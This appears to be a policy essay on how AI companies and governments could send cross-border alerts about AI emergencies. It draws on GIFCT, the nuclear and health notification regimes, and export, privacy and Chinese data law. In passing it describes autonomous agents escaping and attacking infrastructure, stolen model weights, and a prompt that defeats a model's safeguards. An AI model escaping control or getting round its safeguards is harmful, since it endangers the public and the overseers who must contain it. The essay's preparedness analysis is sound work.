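San Diego police got a call about a gunman at a mosque at 11:43 a.m. on 18 May, according to 10News' *Teenage gunmen in San Diego mosque shooting shared live video of attack*. GIFCT did not formally activate its protocol until about 21 hours later (GIFCT, 2026). It says members were already exchanging information by then, so the delay may have done less harm than it seems, but it describes hash sharing and the notice to the US government as steps that followed activation.

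Seven companies joined GIFCT in 2025, including TikTok, GitHub and Anthropic, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). At least one frontier developer that did not help found GIFCT therefore already has experience with a system like this.

### Legal duties in the EU

The protocols are voluntary, but EU law also governs some of what they cover. Under a regulation that has applied since June 2022, an authority in any member state can order a hosting service to remove terrorist content or block access to it across the EU within one hour. The first time an authority sends a company an order, it normally explains the procedure 12 hours beforehand. Companies that systematically fail to comply can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide turnover.

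The one-hour limit starts when the company receives the order, so someone must already have found the video. The limit would have changed little at Christchurch, because Facebook acted within minutes of hearing from the police and copies had already spread.

Companies must also report some threats to governments. Under Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned. If it can't identify that state, it can tell the authorities where it is established, Europol, or both. The terrorist-content regulation has a similar rule for content involving an imminent threat to life.

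The fallback is worth copying for AI, because a company with an emergency often won't know which countries are in danger. Article 18 might already apply to some AI emergencies. Cloud computing can count as hosting, so a provider in Ireland would probably have to tell the police if it learned that a customer was using a stolen model to attack a hospital, but probably not if it knew only that the model was stolen.

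### Secrecy, wrongful removal and control by large firms

The hash database held 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2024 (GIFCT, 2025). Outsiders can't inspect it, so they can't tell how many of those items are really terrorist material. Just Security points out that GIFCT has relied on UN sanctions lists, several of which target al-Qaeda, the Taliban and ISIS, so mistakes fall mostly on Muslim and Middle Eastern communities. It quotes a Twitter employee saying that aggressive enforcement against ISIS can also flag Arabic-language broadcasters.

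One mistaken hash can lead several platforms to remove the same innocent video, and whoever posted it may have to appeal to each platform separately. Bystander footage is a particularly hard case because it may be news or evidence of a crime. GIFCT has at least recognised the problem in its handbook on measuring its responses, which has a section on bystander footage (GIFCT, 2023).

GIFCT commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, a responsible-business consultancy. BSR (2021) warned about overbroad removal and said that a board of four founding companies was "not a sustainable model". It recommended that GIFCT consider sharing decisions with outsiders within two years. Rasmussen (2021) replied for GIFCT in *HRIA Response Letter* that governments cannot add hashes directly and that any company using the database must have an adequate appeals process. The limit on governments is a good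 safeguard because it stops them from having a critic's video removed everywhere by calling it terrorism. However, the companies that removed the material still handle the appeals.

Five years later, companies still hold every seat on GIFCT's board. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have permanent seats, and the members elect up to two more companies each year, currently Discord and Twitch, according to GIFCT's *Governance*. X, formerly Twitter, no longer has a seat. In 2024 some members thought its presence damaged GIFCT's credibility because of Hamas content on the site, according to BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk’s X membership threatens its credibility*. Civil society has a majority on the advisory committee but no vote on activations. In November 2026 GIFCT announced a new Independent Advisory Council to strengthen outside involvement, according to its *News & Updates*.

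Others complain that GIFCT removes too little. The Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, asked why the Buffalo video had spread when the companies "had the benefit of hindsight from Christchurch" (Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT’s Effectiveness In Curbing Extremist Content Online In Question*). Both complaints can be right, because looser matching catches more altered copies but also more innocent videos. However strict the matching is, a platform outside the group can undo much of the members' work.

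### Using the same approach for AI emergencies

The informal stage before activation looks like the most useful part to copy, because an engineer is more likely to mention something strange to a known contact at another company if doing so doesn't start an official emergency. Hugging Face's situation on 16 July, when it knew that an autonomous system had broken in but not whose it was, would fit an Incident Advisory well. AI companies could agree now on similar categories and on a contact for each company and government. Exercises are cheap to run, and publishing the gaps found in a debrief, as GIFCT did after Buffalo, lets outsiders check the following year whether they have been fixed. GIFCT activated its protocol faster for Buffalo than for Halle, which is consistent with practice helping, but it was slower for San Diego than for either.

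Hash-sharing would help much less with AI emergencies. An escaped agent may leave no file to hash, only traces of the addresses it contacted, the accounts it used and its methods. If a model's weights are stolen, the developer could send cloud providers a hash of the file. But the thieves can encrypt the file, train the model a little further, or round its numbers so that it runs on fewer chips. Any of these would defeat an ordinary hash, and a provider usually can't search its customers' encrypted disks. A match would be excellent evidence that a provider is hosting the stolen weights, but a provider could easily be hosting them without finding a match.

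GIFCT's members are also reporting crimes that other people committed, even if hosting the videos embarrasses them. An AI developer may have to report that its own agent is attacking a bank, and a board of its competitors and commercial partners would be poorly placed to decide whether to activate the alert. Meta, Microsoft and Google, which owns YouTube, all develop AI, so on a board like GIFCT's they could vote on warnings about their own models. It would be safer to let any one member, or the victim, activate an alert and have the board decide only when to close it.

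GIFCT usually needs to tell only the government of the country where the attack happened, and the companies do most of the work of removing the video. If the Californian developer's weights are in Ireland, Brazil and Malaysia, three governments have to act, and others may need to prepare. Closing the alert would also be harder. Uploads of an attack video usually decline within a day or two, but a stolen model could still be useful to thieves a year later. An AI alert would therefore need a review date, because a few quiet days would not reliably show that the emergency was over.

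## Choosing between direct reporting and the home government

Drug companies mostly report through a regulator, while GIFCT, the technology industry's group for attack videos, tells the affected government itself. An AI company could do either. Once the Californian developer has written its alert about the stolen weights, someone has to decide where to send it, and there are at least five ways to arrange this:

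1. *Direct reporting.* The developer sends the alert to the alerting body, which passes it to the states that need it.
2. *Routed reporting.* The developer sends it to the US government, which decides whether to pass it on.
3. *Both at once.* The developer sends the same alert to both in the same minute.
4. *Automatic release.* The developer sends the alert to the US government and a sealed copy to the alerting body. If the government hasn't answered within a fixed time, say two hours, the body opens its copy.
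5. *Industry relay.* The developer tells an industry body, which checks the sender and forwards the alert.

All five are only designs, because there is no universal alerting body for AI. The planned channel between the United States and China would be routed reporting with a single foreign recipient. But governments have faced the same choice over nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, and they wrote the current rules for both after a government had kept quiet for too long.

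### Chernobyl and the nuclear convention

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away, where staff at first suspected their own reactor. Moscow announced the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

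Five months later, states adopted a treaty on warning one another, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It covers accidents at private plants as well as state ones, but the company that runs the plant has no role in notifying other countries. Its government must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and any state that the accident may physically affect. The IAEA then informs the other members. Every government and the IAEA must keep a contact point available at all times. The first notice needs to give only the accident's nature, time and place, and the government sends details such as the suspected cause and the weather forecast as they become available.

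The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties to the convention, including four international organisations. Governments must report accidents "forthwith", but the convention sets no deadline in hours, and the government where the accident happens makes the first judgement about whether it could matter abroad. The text gives the IAEA no express power to act on a report that comes directly from a plant manager. If a government stays silent, the others can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but they may have to spend a year on consultations first, and a state can opt out of both procedures when it joins.

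Radiation detectors in other countries can reveal a nuclear accident that a government hasn't reported, which is how Sweden found out about Chernobyl. Other countries have no equivalent detectors for a stolen AI model. If governments copied the nuclear convention for AI, they would depend even more on the state that knew about an emergency to report it honestly.

### SARS and the health regulations

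Doctors in the Chinese province of Guangdong saw the first known cases of SARS, a new and deadly form of pneumonia, in November 2002. On 10 February 2003, WHO's office in Beijing received an email about a strange disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people there in a week. WHO asked the Chinese government about it, and the next day the health ministry reported about 300 cases and five deaths. The email overstated the deaths roughly twentyfold, but it prompted WHO to ask about an outbreak on which the government had volunteered nothing for nearly three months.

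The official answers weren't reliable either. In April a retired military surgeon told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more cases than the government admitted, and the city's official count soon jumped from 37 to 339.

China had not broken WHO's rules by keeping quiet at first, since they then required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Countries rewrote those rules, the International Health Regulations, in 2005. The current text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), still makes governments the main reporters but lets WHO listen to other people:

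- A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of *assessing* that an event may be an international emergency.
- WHO may also take reports from anyone else into account. Before acting on one, it must consult the government concerned and try to get the report verified.
- That government has 24 hours to reply and to hand over whatever information it has.
- If it refuses WHO's offer to help assess the danger, WHO "should" tell other countries what it knows when the risk is large enough. Before the 2024 amendments the word was "may".

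The 24 hours for notification can start well after the first local report. An annex expects countries to be able to assess urgent events within 48 hours, so a notice can arrive three days after that report without missing a deadline. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* also has the health ministry approve the notice before it goes to WHO. This process is too slow for stolen model weights, though it may be acceptable for a disease that spreads over weeks.

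The regulations also give governments a reason to report first. WHO generally can't share a government's own notification with other countries until certain conditions are met, such as WHO confirming international spread. That restriction doesn't apply to reports from other sources, so a government that expects someone else to tell WHO gains some control by reporting first. An AI body could adopt the same rule.

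WHO gives private sources less protection. It must make the information it receives available to states, and it may keep the source's name confidential only where this is "duly justified". A company considering bypassing its government would want a firmer promise of confidentiality.

Such a system would also be a hard sell in Washington. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments and left WHO in January 2026.

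### How nuclear operators warn one another

Nuclear companies founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 in response to Chernobyl. According to the IAEA's *Operators*, every organisation that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to WANO, which has no direct association with governments. Members record equipment failures and other events in a shared database. WANO's *2014 Year-End Highlights Report* (2014) describes the monthly summaries it sends out.

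Ingemar Engkvist, then WANO's chief executive, said in an interview for World Nuclear News' *In Quotes* that confidentiality lets operators discuss their weaknesses without publicity at home or interference from regulators. He said operators are "hostages of each other" because one serious accident would hurt them all. WANO also kept in regular contact with both its Russian and its Ukrainian members during the war, which is good evidence that an industry body can work across a bitter political divide.

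WANO is much weaker evidence that such a body could warn governments. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, its members voted for a worldwide strategy for responding to events, according to WANO (2015). One result was an "early notification" report, which Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) describes as a concise summary for members' chief executives when something newsworthy happens at a plant. The report amplifies what the affected operator has already told the public, and it doesn't go to governments. When fighting endangered the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, Engkvist relied on the IAEA because WANO can't negotiate with states.

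The two organisations did have a useful informal link. Engkvist and the IAEA's director general could reach each other at any hour and sometimes texted in the middle of the night.

### The case for going through the government

Treaties bind states, so if the United States had promised to warn Brazil about AI emergencies, it would still be responsible if it left the job to a company and no warning came. Brazilian officials would also find it easier to act on a message from another government, because they could ask that government questions, request legal help from it and hold it accountable for its answers.

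The strongest reason to report through the home government is probably security. The developer's alert contains the address of a server holding a stolen frontier model. If the alerting body sends that address to a hundred governments, their intelligence services will also learn where they can get a copy. The US government could give the address to Malaysia, where the server is, and send everyone else a warning without it. An alerting body with good rules could do the same, but the company would have to trust it to get this right during an emergency.

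Governments can also check things that a company can't. US intelligence might know who the thieves are, or that a supposed attack is an exercise. Companies also have interests that could bias their reports. A developer might blame foreign spies because that sounds better than admitting it left an account unsecured, or it might report a rival's escaped agent more quickly than its own. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an early warning system in which developers report to government, offers a partial remedy by recommending that the group assessing a loss of control be independent of the developer that reported it.

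### The case for a direct line

A government can also delay or bury an alert. Officials may be asleep, or unsure which department is in charge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that political will isn't enough for a US-China arrangement. Without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise the next step, it says, leaders get "a channel rather than a process". *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* acknowledges that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has no mandate to require incident reports.

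Deliberate silence is worse. A government might stay silent because its own military is using the stolen model, because the news could spoil a trade negotiation, or because the likely victims are in a country it dislikes.

Communication lines between governments have a poor record in crises. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes some of this record. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. The two countries' defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. But in 1999 and 2001 the problem was at the receiving end, so a company calling the same office would have done no better. If a body alerted many states at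 once, it would still reach those that answered, even if others did not.

Direct reporting also assumes that the company can act without its government's permission. It would have achieved nothing at Chernobyl, because the Soviet state ran the plant. A Californian developer could probably send an alert before anyone in the US government objected, but a Chinese developer seems unlikely to bypass its government in the same way. If only American companies reported directly, the alerting body would hear mostly about American failures, and the US government would soon question its own participation.

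### How often an alert would get through

As an invented example, suppose the US government forwards 70% of the alerts it receives from a company, and the company also sends 50% of them directly to the international body. If the two channels fail independently, both fail in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of cases, so at least one copy arrives 85% of the time.

But the two channels may well fail together. A company that needs government contracts might withhold an alert whenever officials do. At least one copy would then reach the international body only 70% of the time, the same as with no direct line, even though the company used the line for half of its alerts.

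The share of alerts that reach the international body is *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*, where *s* is the share that the government forwards and *c* is the chance that the company sends an alert directly when the government doesn't forward it. If *s* is 0.7, 70% of alerts arrive when *c* is 0, 85% when *c* is 0.5, and 97% when *c* is 0.9. Direct reports therefore matter little when the government forwards the alert anyway. Sending the alert to the government and the international body in the same minute should raise *c*, because the company doesn't yet know what the government wants.

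Automatic release helps in a different way, since nobody has to defy anyone. Suppose that, of the 30 alerts in every 100 that the government fails to forward, officials never answer 20 and block 10. Automatic release would deliver the 20, raising the total from 70 to 90. It can't overcome a refusal, although officials may be less willing to refuse if they have to give their name and a reason. US stock-market rules are similar in that a company that asks to delay a cyber disclosure must still disclose on time if the government doesn't answer.

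Extra routes also let through more false alarms. Suppose the government would stop 90% of them, and the company, which doesn't know they are false, sends half directly. If the two routes fail independently, 55% of false alarms would reach other countries, up from 10%. That is a large increase to accept for 15 more real alerts in every 100, unless false alarms are rare or the alerting body checks what it receives. It could mark a company's alert "unconfirmed" and ask the home government to verify it, as WHO does, but allow an hour to answer instead of a day.

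The table gives a rough judgement of each design.

| | Direct | Routed | Both at once | Automatic release | Industry relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes | Hours or days | Minutes | Two hours at most, unless blocked | Minutes, if staffed at night |
| Accuracy | First-hand but unchecked | Government can check | Unchecked at first, then checked | Some time to check | Sender checked, facts perhaps not |
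| Legal authority | Weak | Strong | Strong once the government confirms | Strong if the government agreed in advance | Weak |
| Risk of suppression | Company may stay silent | High | Low, unless both stay silent | Low for neglect, high for refusal | Members may protect one another |
| False or self-serving alerts | High | Lower, but governments have motives too | High at first | Moderate | Moderate |
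| Acceptable to rival states | Doubtful | Most likely | Doubtful | Possible | Only with members from all sides |

For stolen weights, automatic release looks like the best compromise. It gives the government a chance to remove the server's address from most copies, and the warning still goes out if nobody in Washington responds. Two hours is too long to wait when an escaped agent is attacking hospitals abroad, so in that case the company should alert the government and the international body at the same time.

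### Who may report under existing proposals

Most proposals for a US-China channel let only governments report. Under Elmgren and Koh's proposal, the State Department would run the American side with technical help from CAISI, and China's foreign ministry would probably work with the country's internet regulator. Using the channel would be voluntary, and the governments would share technical facts without assigning blame. Companies would take part through CAISI, which already has testing agreements with the large American developers.

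Elmgren and Koh would handle clearly hostile incidents attributed to a state through other mechanisms, but they would include theft by third parties in the channel's scope. On the first night, nobody may know whether a state was behind the Californian theft. It would make sense to treat an unexplained theft as within scope until there is evidence of a state's involvement.

They also want to open the channel before either country has good domestic reporting, because waiting for that could take too long. That seems right, although until domestic reporting improves, the channel can carry only what companies volunteer. After the two governments agreed on a channel in September, IAPS recommended a standard text template for serious incidents and specified who should be notified.

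*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a shorter proposal, gives developers a different role. Governments would have 48 hours to report any incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost more than $200,000, or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour, and a joint group of American and Chinese developers would review the reports. The developers might understand a report better than diplomats would, but they would be judging competitors. The 48 hours would also start when the incident happens rather than when it is discovered. OpenAI found out about the July break-in a week after it ended, so the US government would have missed the deadline before OpenAI could have told it about the incident.

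Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would give industry representatives seats in the subgroups of a standing dialogue, whose tasks would include setting up notification procedures. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose a more modest exchange of technical best practices that pairs senior officials with experts.

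Proposals for wider international arrangements also rely mainly on states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty that would put a network of national AI safety institutes in charge of oversight, with authority to pause dangerous development. However, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's report on a meeting of 36 experts, recommends national databases open to reports from companies, researchers and civil society, as well as shared international collections of incidents. These would help people spot patterns but would not serve as emergency alerts.

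None of these proposals appears to give a company the right to alert an international body on its own. Rival states would probably resist that right more than they would resist the body itself. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes President Xi calling for "early warning and emergency response systems" for AI. Xi's call is encouraging, but it does not include letting Chinese companies report abroad.

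### Passing a warning on

Reporting through the home government works only if the office that receives an alert is allowed to share it. In the EU, Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the European Commission and member states exchange confidential information with authorities in a non-EU country if they have a confidentiality agreement with that country. The rule covers other countries' authorities, so an international alerting body might need its own arrangement.

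Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use Article 78(5) because the AI Office will receive reports that could help protect Americans. They argue that most of the work of reporting is done once a report exists.

Some US state laws also limit the onward sharing of reports, including those on the models that companies use internally, which are often their most capable. A company that has filed a report with California therefore shouldn't assume that the report will reach even the federal government.

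A nuclear reporting system run through the OECD handles this more simply, because each report comes with permission to share it. The authority that receives a report decides how widely to share it within its own country for official purposes, unless the sender has marked it confidential. Participating countries should get each report within three working days, which is far too slow for an alert, but an AI company could give the same kind of permission through the sharing label on its alert. Its consent would probably remove many of the objections based on its own trade secrets, though not those based on export or secrecy law.

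### When the companies are in different countries

Suppose the developer is in California, one stolen copy of its model is in an Irish data centre owned by a Seattle company, and the thieves are using that copy to attack a bank in São Paulo. Each party has only part of the evidence.

The nuclear convention puts the duty to report on the state with jurisdiction or control over the facility or the company. Here that could be the United States or Ireland, and each might wait for the other. Under the health regulations, a government reports events on its own territory, so the United States, Ireland and Brazil might all have to report. The regulations also ask governments to tell WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, about certain dangers outside their territory that they discover through imported cases or goods. A similar rule for AI would let Brazil report the Irish server without first proving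 where the attack began.

If the cloud provider could report only through its home government, its night staff in Dublin would tell headquarters in Seattle, headquarters would tell the US government, and the US government might eventually tell the Irish government. The provider should call the Irish authorities itself.

Making the company at fault responsible for the alert wouldn't work either, because identifying that company could take months. According to The Future Society's report, contracts typically stop companies in the AI supply chain from seeing one another's data, so each can plausibly claim that the harm began somewhere else.

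It would be better to let any of the three send the first alert and have the others reuse its incident number. The developer's home government could then lead the follow-up, since the developer knows the model best. If nobody knows who developed the model, the victim's government would have to lead until someone finds out.

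## Clearing what may legally leave the country

Whichever company sends the first alert, its lawyers have to check whether the contents may cross a border. Most of the laws restrict particular kinds of information, so the answer depends on what the message contains. Suppose the Californian developer drafts four versions of its alert to Malaysia, each adding information to the previous one.

| Version | What it adds |
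|---|---|
| Bare warning | "Someone has copied the weights of our newest model, which can break into well-defended networks. A copy is in Malaysia. Call this number." |
| Technical indicators | The server's address, a hash of the file, and the unpatched flaw in file-transfer software that let the thieves in |
| User data | The name, email address and card number on a customer account that the thieves used to study the model, with 40 of their prompts and the model's replies |
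| Model details | How the model runs, a prompt that gets around its safeguards, and a sample of the attack code it writes |

### US export controls

The US Export Administration Regulations cover technology as well as goods, and define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item. Under section 734.13, emailing controlled technology abroad is an export, and so is releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States. The bare warning contains no such information. Separate rules cover technical data about weapons, but they would matter only if the developer had built the model for military use.

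The technical indicators can probably be exported legally too. The regulations control some technology for hacking tools, but a note to entry 4E001 on the control list exempts "cyber incident response", meaning the exchange of necessary information with whoever is responsible for fixing an incident. Malaysia's cyber agency would fit that description. An alerting body would fit if it coordinated the response, but this is less clear if it only forwarded messages.

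The fourth version is the hard one, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department showed how quickly the rules for models can change. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that on 12 June Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department let selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls entirely, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

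The letter cited a statute on emerging technology, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), and section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which concerns foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law novel. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts the legal basis, because users see a model's answers but never its weights. Rozenshtein found the authority plausible. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the letter a week later.

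The June letter controlled the models, not statements about them, so Anthropic could still have sent a bare warning abroad that month. But for two weeks its foreign engineers could not have run either model to investigate an incident. Sending the sample of attack code would have been riskier. Harvard Law Review discusses Rozenshtein's suggestion that a single output might count as technology if someone needed it to develop a controlled item. The letter didn't rely on that theory, but a cautious lawyer would take it into account.

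The department can also act fast, and this type of letter goes confidentially to one company. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and didn't have to, according to S&P Global (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the White House's AI task force, has since vowed to use export controls, among other tools, against companies that don't cooperate, as The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports. The threat has no legal force of its own, but a company thinking of alerting other countries against the US government's wishes would have to take it seriously.

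A warning prompted the June letter. Mayer Brown cites reports that another US company had told officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that an administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. Even so, other developers have seen a report of a weakness lead to a worldwide shutdown within days.

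In November the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its chip export restrictions to remote use, which affects cloud providers (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule covers who may use the chips and doesn't stop a provider from sending a warning. But a provider that reports a suspicious Chinese customer might be admitting that it broke the rule.

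### Secrecy orders

The FBI can demand customer records with a national security letter and, under 18 U.S.C. § 2709(c), forbid the company to disclose the demand. Section 2705(b) lets a court impose similar secrecy on warrants and subpoenas. These orders cover the government's request, not the incident behind it, so a developer that discovered the theft itself can still warn Malaysia.

Clearing an alert is difficult when a government request led the company to discover the emergency. Suppose the FBI asks about an account on Friday morning, and engineers who check it discover a theft by lunchtime. An alert that names the account, or explains why the company checked it, could reveal the request. A warning that leaves out both details would probably be safe, but the company would want the FBI's agreement first, and someone at the FBI would have to be available to give it.

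Cloud companies have complained about such orders for years. Microsoft could not discuss its challenge to a national security letter until a court unsealed the case in 2014 (Redmond Channel Partner, *Microsoft Says It Blocked FBI Request To Access Customer's Data*, 2014). Two years later it sued the Justice Department, arguing that secrecy orders had become, in its president's words, "too routine" (The Intercept, *Microsoft Says U.S. Is Abusing Secret Warrants*, 2016).

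Under one narrow exception, section 2703(h)(5), a provider may tell a foreign government that US authorities have demanded the messages of one of its nationals or residents. The exception lifts only court-ordered secrecy under section 2705, and only for governments that have a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act of 2018. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but Ireland, Brazil and Malaysia do not appear to.

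### User data and the Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986, found in the U.S. Code under *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, bars communications companies from giving the contents of customers' stored messages to "any person or entity", with exceptions. The emergency exception, section 2702(b)(8), lets a company give contents to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

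Neither Malaysia's police nor an international alerting body is a "governmental entity" under the emergency exception, because section 2711(4) limits the term to federal and state bodies in the United States and their subdivisions. That definition excludes foreign governments even though Congress deleted the words "Federal, State, or local" from the exception in 2006. The theft of a model doesn't endanger anyone's life by itself, so on the first night the exception might not allow a provider to give the thieves' prompts even to the FBI.

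The Act treats names, addresses and payment details differently, restricting their disclosure only to a governmental entity. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* confirms that this restriction does not cover foreign governments. So the developer can give the Malaysian police the name on the account, but needs an emergency or some other exception to volunteer the same name to the FBI.

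Another exception, section 2702(b)(5), is more useful for thefts. It allows a provider to disclose contents when necessary to protect its own "rights or property", and it doesn't limit who may receive them. The developer could argue that it has to send the thieves' prompts to Malaysia to get its weights back. It couldn't easily argue this if a customer were using its model to attack a hospital in São Paulo, because the hospital isn't the developer's property. The law therefore seems to make it easier to send chats abroad to recover stolen weights than to protect foreign patients.

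All this assumes that the Act covers conversations with an AI model, which it probably does. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, points out that for more than 20 years courts have treated data sent to a website as a communication, even though only a computer receives it. Federal agents also cited the Act when they obtained a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, although Pfefferkorn acknowledges that they may have copied standard wording. Coverage under section 2702(a)(2) is less certain, because that section protects material a company stores or processes for customers only if the company is not allowed to access it for other services, and many AI companies are allowed to use chats to improve their models. Even so, a company would be unwise to assume during an emergency that the Act doesn't apply to it.

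The Act doesn't protect a company's own test logs, because no customer wrote them. It would not have stopped OpenAI from giving its escaped agents' logs to anyone in July.

In practice companies send chats and emails through the FBI, and this can be quick. After the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo in January 2015, the FBI asked Microsoft for the suspects' emails and had them 45 minutes later to pass on to France. After the Paris attacks that November, Microsoft answered 14 requests in an average of 30 minutes each, according to its *Our work to protect customers and help the law keep up*. In both cases governments already knew whom they were looking for and asked, so these times don't show how long the FBI would take to pass on something a company volunteered.

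After the killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had banned the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without referring it to the police. In a letter for the company, O'Leary (2026) promised direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement. O'Leary gives no legal basis for sending chats to Canadian police, and the emergency exception wouldn't provide one.

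The Justice Department's bulk-data rule, 28 C.F.R. Part 202, is unlikely to block the alert. *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Department of Justice, 2025) sets out the rule, which restricts deals that would give China, Russia and a few other countries large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. For ordinary identifiers, such as names linked to email addresses, the threshold is 100,000 people. The alert covers one account, and sending it free of charge isn't a sale, an employment agreement or a supply contract. The rule would matter more if the developer hired a Chinese security firm to help and gave it the full customer logs.

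### Chinese law

A Chinese developer in the same position would have less freedom. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and Article 48 sets fines of up to 5 million yuan in serious cases. Article 36 doesn't clearly cover an international alerting body, which is neither a court nor a police force. But lawyers tend to advise foreign clients to read the law broadly, so a company would probably ask for approval first and wait for an answer, which the law sets no deadline for giving.

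The state-secrets law, revised in 2024, could block even the bare warning. Under Article 13, information about science, technology and economic development can be secret. Officials can also classify an incident after it happens. Article 64 requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if they leaked. A company might not know which category information from its regulator falls into.

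Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work and keep its secrets. The law does not regulate exports, though people often misread it that way. American officials usually expect Beijing to use the law to make companies spy, while Chinese officials point to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to follow the law and respect individual rights. For an alert, the duty of secrecy matters more. If an intelligence agency were investigating the theft, the company would have to keep that out of its message.

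The 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities are the clearest obstacle. Article 7 gives the maker of a product two days to report a flaw to the industry ministry. Article 9(7) forbids anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker. Details of the unpatched flaw in the second version of the alert could therefore go to an American company that made the file-transfer software, but not to Malaysia's cyber agency or an alerting body. It isn't clear whether a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards counts as a vulnerability under these rules.

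China has enforced these rules more strictly than their text requires. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found the Log4Shell flaw, one of the most serious in years, and told the American foundation that maintains the software. The rules allow that and only encourage people who find flaws in someone else's product to tell the ministry. But the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not reported the flaw to it promptly. After that, a Chinese cloud provider is unlikely to warn foreigners before its own government, even when the rules permit it.

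### Personal data leaving the EU

If the cloud provider in Dublin sends the alert, the bare warning raises no problem because it contains no personal data. The server's address can be personal data if someone can lawfully trace it to an individual, but an address in a data centre can usually be traced only to a company.

The name, email address and prompts are personal data, and Chapter V of the GDPR restricts sending personal data to countries outside the EU and, expressly, to international organisations. The simplest legal basis for a transfer is Article 45, under which the European Commission can find that a country protects data well enough. The Commission has made no such finding for Malaysia, so the provider would need one of the exceptions in Article 49.

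Article 49(1)(f) allows a transfer to protect someone's vital interests, but only if the person whose data it is can't give consent, as with an unconscious patient abroad. It wouldn't cover a thief, who can consent but would refuse. Article 49(1)(d) fits better because it covers "important reasons of public interest", provided that EU or national law recognises the interest. One example in the recitals is contact tracing for infectious diseases, and stopping a dangerous cyberattack seems comparable. Data protection authorities read these exceptions narrowly, so the provider could probably justify sending one account's details but not its whole customer list.

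The provider can also tell the Irish police, which involves no transfer abroad at all, and leave them to contact Malaysia.

### Why governments want to control the details

An alert can show its readers how to carry out an attack. The prompt in the fourth version, like the server's address, would be useful to any intelligence service that received it and to anyone who had hacked a recipient. The unpatched flaw carries a similar risk until the vendor releases a fix. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the June letter by saying officials feared military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get the models.

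Another reason to protect user data is that thieves often use other people's accounts. The name in the third version may therefore belong to an innocent person, whom foreign police could arrest.

These are good reasons to hold back details, but not the bare warning. The thieves already know what they have stolen.

| Version | From the United States | From China | From the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare warning | Usually free to go, unless it would reveal a secret request | State-secrets law, if officials have classified the incident | Free to go |
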